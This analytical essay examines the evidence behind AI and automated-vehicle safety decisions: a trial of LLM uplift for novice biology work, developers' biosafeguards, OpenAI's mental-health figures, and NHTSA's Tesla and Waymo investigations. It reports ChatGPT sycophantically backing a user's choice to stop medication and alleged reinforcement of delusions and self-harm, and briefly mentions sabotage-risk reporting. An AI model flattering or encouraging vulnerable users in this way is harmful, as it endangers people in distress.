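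The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that modeled parts of a longer procedure but involved no dangerous pathogens. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, so refusals were less of a problem than in the RAND study. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

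The trial's preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
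| Core tasks, pooled model | | | 1.32 | 95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled model | | | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The main result is based on nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have turned its apparent disadvantage into an advantage. With so few successes, the confidence interval is wide. It includes both a success rate three quarters lower than the internet group's and one more than two and a half times as high.

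Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the tasks, and chose the number of participants to give 90% power to detect that gap. The tasks proved much harder, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. A non-significant result was therefore only about one and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds.

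Other measures suggest some benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and finished cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

These results are suggestive, but each has a weakness. The same people went through the 21 steps in order, so the steps are not independent pieces of evidence. The success rate for cell culture was significantly higher only after the researchers excluded people who had missed more than four sessions, and dropping out may have been related to having AI. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each measured a different skill. With OpenAI's approach, the cell-culture result would not have been significant.

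### What the estimate of 1.4 rules out

Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, which produced the last two rows of the table. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, novices with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as novices without it. The 95% *credible interval* was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. The upper limit matches that of the main outcome only by coincidence.

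If the statistical model is right, AI from mid-2025 is very unlikely to have multiplied the average novice's success on such a task by more than 2.6. This counts against claims that these AI models let beginners work like experts. The interval is also consistent with AI reducing success by a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues describe the likely uplift as modest, which fits the middle of the interval better than its upper end. Their model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits their figures well, the probability that AI more than doubles success is roughly 13%. A company could not ignore that possibility when deciding whether to drop a safeguard against mass casualties, though it could when deciding whether to offer a study aid.

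Whether the trial shows that the uplift is tolerable depends on the equivalence margin. The pooled estimate would pass with a margin of three times the internet group's rate but fail with a margin of twice that rate. Nobody set a margin beforehand, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift for novices is meaningful.

Settling the question would take a much larger trial. With success rates this low, and assuming AI has no effect, researchers would need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that AI does not double the rate. If AI actually raised the rate by a factor of 1.4, they would need nearly 1,200 per group. About 80 per group would be enough if they chose an outcome that a quarter of the internet group could achieve, but an easier outcome would be weaker evidence of whether anyone could complete the whole procedure.

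The pooled estimate is also an average. Safeguards against misuse have to account for the few people who would gain the most from a model, and they may gain far more than a typical student. The researchers looked for groups that gained more than others and found none, but only cell culture had enough successes for this analysis.

### Why a result on 2025 models expires

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any they had tested. Participants had started the trial with Claude Opus 4 and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last weeks. Marcus had raised the same problem with OpenAI's study, writing that we could learn nothing about GPT-5 from a reassuring result for GPT-4.

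The reasons the models didn't help more suggest that the result may not last. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer such errors. People may also get better at using the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier users did no better at cell culture, though, so more practice might not have helped much.

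Some of the obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. Many people expect that a lack of what biologists call *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to put into words, will keep novices from succeeding even when a model gives them correct instructions.

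In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. The trial offers some support for both views. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. But few participants in either group completed all the core tasks in eight weeks.

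The trial makes it hard to justify estimating each new model's uplift from its score on written questions, even though this would be much cheaper than running another trial. Models that had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks gave novices little measurable help, and higher scores on the same benchmarks might bring a large increase in uplift or almost none. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate and call for repeated trials as models and users change.

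### Safeguards switched on without proof of danger

Developers were already adding protections without waiting for a significant result. In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on questions about weapons and stronger defences against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out the danger as it had for earlier models, and its policy at the time did not allow lighter protection for a model that might be near the threshold.

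According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the protections when its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, because it expected that later models might. It therefore had working filters ready when the evidence became unclear. A company that waits for proof of danger before building safeguards has to delay the release or release the model without them.

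In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use other software for its user, as High capability in biology and activated the safeguards that go with that rating. OpenAI defines High capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the rating even though the *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this.

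These decisions reverse the burden of proof in OpenAI's 2024 study, where uplift had to be statistically significant before it counted. Where the burden falls can affect a company's decision more than the data do. Given the main result of the 2026 trial, a company that adds safeguards only after proof of danger could leave them off, while one that removes safeguards only after proof of safety could keep them on, because the data are compatible with a large uplift.

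Outside opinion of OpenAI's precaution varied. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* pointed to test results that suggested a greater risk than before. For example, ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten difficult biology questions in one set, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

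AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, by a critic of the companies' safety testing, concluded instead that the system performed about as well as o3. Ten questions are too few to settle this, since a gap of two or three answers could easily come from the choice of questions. But if the critic is right, OpenAI either should have rated o3 High too or had a reason for caution other than greater ability. Under a rule that requires proof of safety, the company does not have to show that anything has changed, so it is harder for outsiders to tell why a rating changed.

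### What would justify withdrawing a precaution

Anthropic promised to continue evaluating Claude Opus 4 when it activated the protections. It wrote that it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough for that conclusion.

The cheapest evidence comes from testing for abilities that a dangerous model would need. If a model reliably fails at something essential, developers can rule out the danger without a trial. This still worked for weaker models in 2025. The Longterm Wiki records that Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4 and ruled out the need for ASL-3. Once a model passes, the tests can no longer rule out the danger, but they also don't show that the model would help anyone in practice. Developers then have to rely on trials with people, which are slower and far more expensive.

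Hong and colleagues' trial comes closest to directly testing Anthropic's precaution, because the models participants could use included Claude Opus 4 without its safety classifiers. The result would not justify removing the protections. Participants could switch freely between companies' models, so the trial does not isolate the effect of Opus 4, and no participant was trying to get the most out of a model as a determined attacker would. The trial also does not show that the precaution was necessary.

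To support withdrawal, a trial would need a margin the developer had published in advance, enough participants to test it, and people skilled at drawing out a model's abilities. It would also have to include the newest model the decision covers. Evidence about Claude Opus 4 alone could justify removing the filters only from Claude Opus 4, and by then most users would have moved to a more capable successor.

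Changes outside the model could also alter the case. OpenAI noted in 2024 that how much access to information is dangerous depends on how easily people can get the equipment and services to act on it. A given uplift would be less dangerous if these were more tightly controlled, but a developer that based a withdrawal on such controls would have to keep checking that they were still in place.

Neither company appears to have withdrawn its precaution. In February 2026, Anthropic counted the ASL-3 safeguards among its policy's successes, noting that they had proved feasible and had led it to develop more accurate filters. Its July 2026 policy keeps them in force.

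Critics of a rule-out standard can object that it makes every precaution permanent, because the absence of risk may never be provable. This objection is partly answered by the fact that a developer has to show only that a model is below a threshold, which Anthropic managed to do for Claude Sonnet 4. But the objection becomes stronger as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote of another threshold, for automating AI research, that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but did not rely on that judgement alone and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

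A permanent precaution may be acceptable if it imposes little burden. Anthropic's filters target a narrow class of content. They require what the company calls a moderate amount of additional computing, and they sometimes block legitimate questions, mainly from people doing honest work in biology. That burden is reasonable when weighed against a small chance of a very large number of deaths. This reasoning would be harder to accept for a precaution that kept a useful model from the public altogether.

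If a developer will leave its filters on regardless of what a trial finds, it has less reason to keep paying for trials. It would still need the results to judge how strong the filters must be and whether a newer model is more dangerous than they were built to handle.

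## OpenAI's loosening of ChatGPT restrictions after mental-health concerns

OpenAI kept its biological safeguards because it could not rule out a danger, but it was quicker to announce that it would loosen the restrictions it had added to ChatGPT to protect users in distress. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. To support that claim, he needed evidence that the fix worked and would keep working with fewer restrictions.

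### From new restrictions to a promise to relax them

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a user who reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up.

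The criticism continued after the withdrawal, and one family sued OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son. In August, OpenAI acknowledged the risk to vulnerable users and promised better crisis detection, according to Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025). It also admitted that safeguards that worked in short conversations could become less reliable in long ones, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported in September.

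That month, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. It was testing this by the end of September. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, acknowledged users' "strong reactions" to the switching.

On 14 October, only eleven days after OpenAI released an updated default model, Altman wrote that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he planned to give ChatGPT more personality and let it fulfil requests it had previously blocked, eventually including erotica for verified adults.

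### The figures OpenAI published

On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the models' actual ones. A response counts as "undesired" if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good behaviour.

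| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in real use since the 15 August model | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall on difficult conversations compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
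| Automated score on difficult conversations, 15 August model to 3 October model | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the 0.15% whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week amounted to about 1.2 million people. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) gives a similar figure. The number over a year would be higher, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks.

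The clinicians' judgements are the most independent evidence in the table, since OpenAI used its written guides both to train the model and to score it automatically. But clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they rejected responses. Two clinicians who each rejected half of all responses at random would agree 50% of the time, but if each rejected a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time, which is close to the 71% observed.

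Such random disagreement usually makes a real improvement look smaller, so it doesn't explain the falls of 39–52%. It would be a bigger problem if the clinicians knew which model wrote each response, and OpenAI did not say whether they did.

### Better answers and safer users

OpenAI measured how ChatGPT answers, while Altman's claim was about the risk to users. The number of users harmed depends on how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, how often it answers them badly, and how often a bad answer leads to harm. OpenAI's data show that bad answers became less frequent. Nobody followed users to find out whether fewer of them hurt themselves or lost touch with reality.

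The percentage fall also doesn't show how many bad answers remain, because OpenAI did not publish the starting rate in real use. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had been getting an undesired response each week, a 65% fall would reduce that from 120,000 people to 42,000. If the starting rate had been 1%, the number would fall from 12,000 to 4,200.

Undesired responses can range from incomplete answers to ones that encourage suicide. If OpenAI mainly eliminated the milder failures, the most dangerous ones may have fallen by much less than 65%. A separate count of the worst responses would show whether this happened, although the numbers would be small and therefore noisy.

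The October figures also describe a model with the restrictions in place, so they cannot show how users would be affected by a chatbot that had more personality and wrote erotica.

### Counting a rare condition

OpenAI relies on an automated system to find conversations that show distress. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate system produces many false alarms because it checks so many people who do not have it.

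Suppose that 500 people in every million show real signs of psychosis or mania, and the system finds 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people, it would flag 700 people per million in total. That rate of 0.07% matches OpenAI's estimate, but 43% of the flags would be false alarms.

If an engineer then changes the system and the false alarms double to 600, the reported share rises to 0.10%, an increase of more than 40%, even though nothing about the users has changed. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers, and that it had to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases. It did not publish how many of its flags were correct or what fraction of real cases it found.

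The cases the system misses may matter more than its false alarms. Indirect references to suicide are harder for the system to flag. ChatGPT is probably also more likely to misunderstand them and answer badly, and bad answers in the conversations the system misses would not be counted.

Detection errors can also distort the measured fall in undesired responses. If a revised detection system picks up more of the mild cases, which are easier to answer well, the share of bad answers will fall even if the model hasn't changed. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to apply the same version of the detection system to conversations from both periods.

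### Why one before-and-after comparison is not a trend

The fall of 65–80% is between two versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI released seven weeks apart. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how much the rate normally varies from month to month, which is why trend tests need a longer series.

The change was also large, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the August model was unusually bad and that October was only a return to normal. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o, an older model, is evidence against this, but it used difficult test conversations instead of a sample of ordinary ones.

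Besides improving the model, OpenAI had by the end of October begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It attributed the 65% fall in bad responses about suicide and self-harm to the improved model and the additional safeguards together. Anyone deciding which restrictions to relax would need to know how much each change contributed.

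### How difficult test conversations affect the result

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it puts the older models at a disadvantage in comparisons. Suppose two models each answer 10% of conversations badly, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of conversations the first model answers badly, it scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, although they are equally safe overall.

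OpenAI's tests were less one-sided than that, but their results fit what we would expect from this effect. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August model retrospectively. The two self-harm tests already existed.

| Test | Failures, 15 August model | Failures, 3 October model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
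| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent (existing) | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

Another explanation is that OpenAI had more room to improve on delusions and dependence, because it had only recently begun to train its models on them, while it had worked on self-harm for years. Both explanations may be partly right. Testing both models on new conversations, chosen without reference to either model's failures, would help show how much each explanation contributes.

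OpenAI warned that these failure rates are not representative of average traffic, so estimates that apply them to all conversations, such as those by Mengesha and colleagues, are probably too high.

### Adler's demand for evidence and OpenAI's reasons

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, responded to Altman in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models in 2021, after a role-playing game built on its technology was found to be producing sexual fantasies, some involving children. Adler recalled that the company objected less to erotica itself than to users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots, which it had no tools to manage safely.

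He doubted that OpenAI had the problem under control four years later, and thought it should prove its claim. He wanted it to report publicly on mental-health risks at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do on other safety issues. He welcomed the October figures as a small step but complained that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as quoted by Deepfake Watch.

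Adler is right that one set of figures can't show whether things have improved. But he was criticising figures on the share of users in distress, and even a history of those would not have shown this. The share could rise because more people in crisis turn to ChatGPT, even if it responds to them better than before. Quarterly figures on bad responses, split by severity, would be more useful.

OpenAI keeps improving its definitions and warned in October that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, so it could object that such a series would mislead. It had already dealt with part of this problem by running its new tests on the August model. It could also keep a fixed set of old conversations, within the limits of its privacy rules, and grade them again whenever the definitions change.

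Altman relaxed the restrictions mainly because, he wrote, they had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*). He also argued for treating adults like adults. OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, noted that rivals such as xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots.

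If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week, a restriction on everyone also affects the other 99.85%, many of whom gain nothing from it. This is a serious argument for safeguards that respond to signs of distress rather than blanket restrictions. But those safeguards work only as well as the distress can be detected, and a person can become dependent on a chatbot over months without writing a message that looks alarming.

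In May 2026, OpenAI reported on safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. Its internal tests found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries in everyday chats.

### What became of the relaxed restrictions

Altman promised to relax the restrictions "in most cases" without saying which cases, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the promise he kept. The plan for erotica is easier to follow. Altman had intended to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, but that month he told staff to focus on ChatGPT's core features, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*.

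In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a worldwide system that predicts whether a user is under 18, and some adults complained that it had mistaken them for teenagers. In March, OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide) said the company was putting higher priorities first, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time".

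Later that month, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority reported that the company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Five months earlier, in October 2025, Altman had treated the matter as settled enough to announce a launch.

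Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). In August, amid lawsuits over suicides, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) described as having stronger safeguards and monitoring. The teen version restricts content about self-harm and eating disorders more tightly and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user.

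*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that OpenAI could give adults the same protections as children but chooses not to. Some difference is reasonable because adults have a stronger claim to make their own choices, but age is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. Adler's essay mentions a 35-year-old man who killed himself after losing access to a ChatGPT persona he loved.

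### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI kept its promise to run the new tests routinely. The system card for GPT-5.1, published in November 2025, included them, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025).

By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users to test its models. These users keep a conversation going and react to what the model writes, which is closer to the long exchanges in which OpenAI's safeguards had been weakest. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm in this test than the model it replaced, but that it "did not observe an increase" in undesired responses in an experiment with real users. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate why the two results differed.

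The experiment is reassuring only if it was large enough to detect a meaningful increase in bad answers. Suppose 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking and the old model answers 2% of those badly. OpenAI would need about 28 million messages for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise in bad answers. A service of ChatGPT's size can easily collect that many, so OpenAI could publish a confidence interval for the change.

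OpenAI also cautioned that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable because its tests and graders change. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol mainly with the model's immediate predecessor. Including the October 2025 model in every new card would provide the fixed baseline needed to detect a slow decline.

In a more recent update, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reported that the updated model scored 48.68 (standard error about 0.97) on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental-health situations, down from 51.73. If the old score had the same standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 0.4 to 5.7 points.

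The model therefore probably got worse on this test, though perhaps only slightly. The update was meant to reduce flattery, which had contributed to the original problem, so it may have made ChatGPT safer but less helpful in other ways. Shorter answers may also lose points because they cover less, as OpenAI has found with its general health benchmark.

### Outside tests and lawsuits

In August 2026, OpenAI reported "strong performance" on its own tests of teen safety. But in October, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses media and technology for children, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026: *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Some of the promised protections did not work as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

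Testers who look for failures can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. The average rate of bad responses could therefore have fallen even though testers still found failures. Their findings do show that outsiders should not treat a company's description of its safeguards as proof that they work.

A week later, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety, so courts may have to examine how well its public assurances matched its evidence.

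*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect and that it had built age-specific protections that many competing products lack. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits. The states' allegations had not been proven in court when Geo News reported on them in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

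The growing number of lawsuits does not show that the risk rose after October 2025. People often sue long after the events, so some cases filed in 2026 may concern conversations with models that OpenAI has since replaced. For the same reason, if ChatGPT had become safer, the number of new cases would take time to fall.

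## Closed investigations and reduced crash reporting for automated vehicles

Outsiders can follow the risk from automated cars more closely than the risk from ChatGPT, where they could not tell how often conversations went wrong. Companies know how many miles their cars drive, and a federal order requires them to report crashes. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also makes formal decisions to open and close investigations. NHTSA's documents seldom support reading a closed investigation as an official finding that a risk has gone away.

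### Tesla Autopilot: one file closed, another opened

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA investigated whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

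- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2.03 million cars with Autopilot and sent them a software update meant to make the driver warnings more effective.

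NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024, citing the recall. It had established that Autopilot's controls were too weak, but not that Tesla's remedy worked, so on the same day it opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the query lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that had received the update. The update therefore did not end such crashes, but the counts don't show whether it made them rarer, because the 467 earlier crashes had built up over years, while the 20 occurred in less than five months. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need the miles driven with Autopilot on in each, and the date each car got the update.

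NHTSA also tested updated cars, which it can do without waiting for crashes. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. Warning times should vary little between runs, so even a few such tests can be informative, but only about the condition tested.

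The query's third question is whether drivers use the remedy. Part of it works only if the owner opts in, and the driver can easily switch it off. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars as remedied by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of those recalled. That figure includes every car that received the update, whether or not the driver left all of it on. Tesla had also issued other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

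Two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### Why NHTSA closed its first Waymo investigation

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) for the first Waymo investigation, opened on 13 May 2024, lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes. Cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. Others had apparently disobeyed traffic signals or signs, driven towards oncoming traffic or entered construction zones.

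NHTSA closed its investigation of Waymo's self-driving cars in July 2025 without further action, citing two recalls and its own analysis of the available data (Shepardson, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). Waymo had issued the first recall after one of its cars hit a utility pole. The second concerned 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and late 2024 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions*, 2025).

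NHTSA had more time to judge this remedy than it had to judge the Autopilot remedy. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) limits the barrier fault to software from before a release on 7 November 2024, so the newer software had been on the road for over eight months when NHTSA closed the investigation. Waymo reported low-speed collisions with gate arms during that time, including one in Los Angeles in December 2024 (NHTSA's *Report 30270-9561*) and one in Atlanta in April 2025 (NHTSA's *Report 30270-10561*). In both, the car stopped for the closed gate and then tried to follow another vehicle through, which may be a different fault from failing to detect a barrier.

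By the end of the investigation, the file had grown from 22 reports to 367, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. NHTSA had been looking for similar incidents, and the fleet had grown from about 444 cars to more than 1,500, so the increase does not show that the cars were getting worse.

Neither recall dealt with construction zones, although the investigation covered them. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, 2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reported at least 13 such incidents, and that Waymo had already barred its cars from freeways while it worked on a fix. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, after NHTSA closed the investigation, so the earlier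 data hardly covered the roads where the same kind of mistake returned.

Some readers concluded more from the closure than NHTSA had stated. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, described the closure as "finding no systemic safety violations". It also stated that none of the incidents caused an injury, which was true of the original 22 but not of all the incidents in the final count.

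When NHTSA closed another investigation, into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, it wrote that the closure "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", as Electrek quoted. NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2026 because it said incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had issued fixes. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software* reports that the investigation covered about 2.59 million vehicles and found no injuries. Three months later, NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)).

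These two decisions depend on how much harm the fault does, and neither requires a flat trend. That approach is reasonable for dented garage doors, since a mistaken closure would do little harm and NHTSA can open a new investigation. It would be a poor basis for closing the Autopilot query, because that fault has killed people.

### School buses: an old risk or a new one

Less than three months after closing its first Waymo investigation, NHTSA opened another. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) for the new investigation cites only this incident, which NHTSA found in a media report. NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two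 million miles a week.

On the evidence so far, the school-bus incidents had a different cause from anything in the earlier recalls. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its arm. But NHTSA had already examined this general kind of risk in its first investigation, since closed, which covered cars that disobeyed traffic signals and signs.

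NHTSA's main source of data was unlikely to reveal the fault, because companies have to report crashes and a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anything. In the first file, NHTSA had to use public sources to find incidents that didn't involve a crash. Waymo's crash rate could therefore have been falling while its cars illegally passed more buses.

Austin's school district had better data because cameras on its buses recorded the violations (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2025, the district told Waymo that it had documented 19 violations and asked the company not to operate while children were getting on and off buses. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to suspend service at those hours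 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025), but Waymo did issue a recall in December. Waymo said all its cars had received the fix by 17 November.

The cameras recorded another violation on 1 December. By mid-January, the district's total was at least 24, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026). There were 19 violations in the roughly 13 school weeks before the fix and about five in the five or six school weeks after it. The weekly rate fell by more than a third, but a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in four if the fix had done nothing.

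A count of violations also doesn't show what caused each one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The software seems to have done part of its job here, and a human made the mistake, but the danger to the children was the same. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the Waymo's behavior was not unusually bad for that street.

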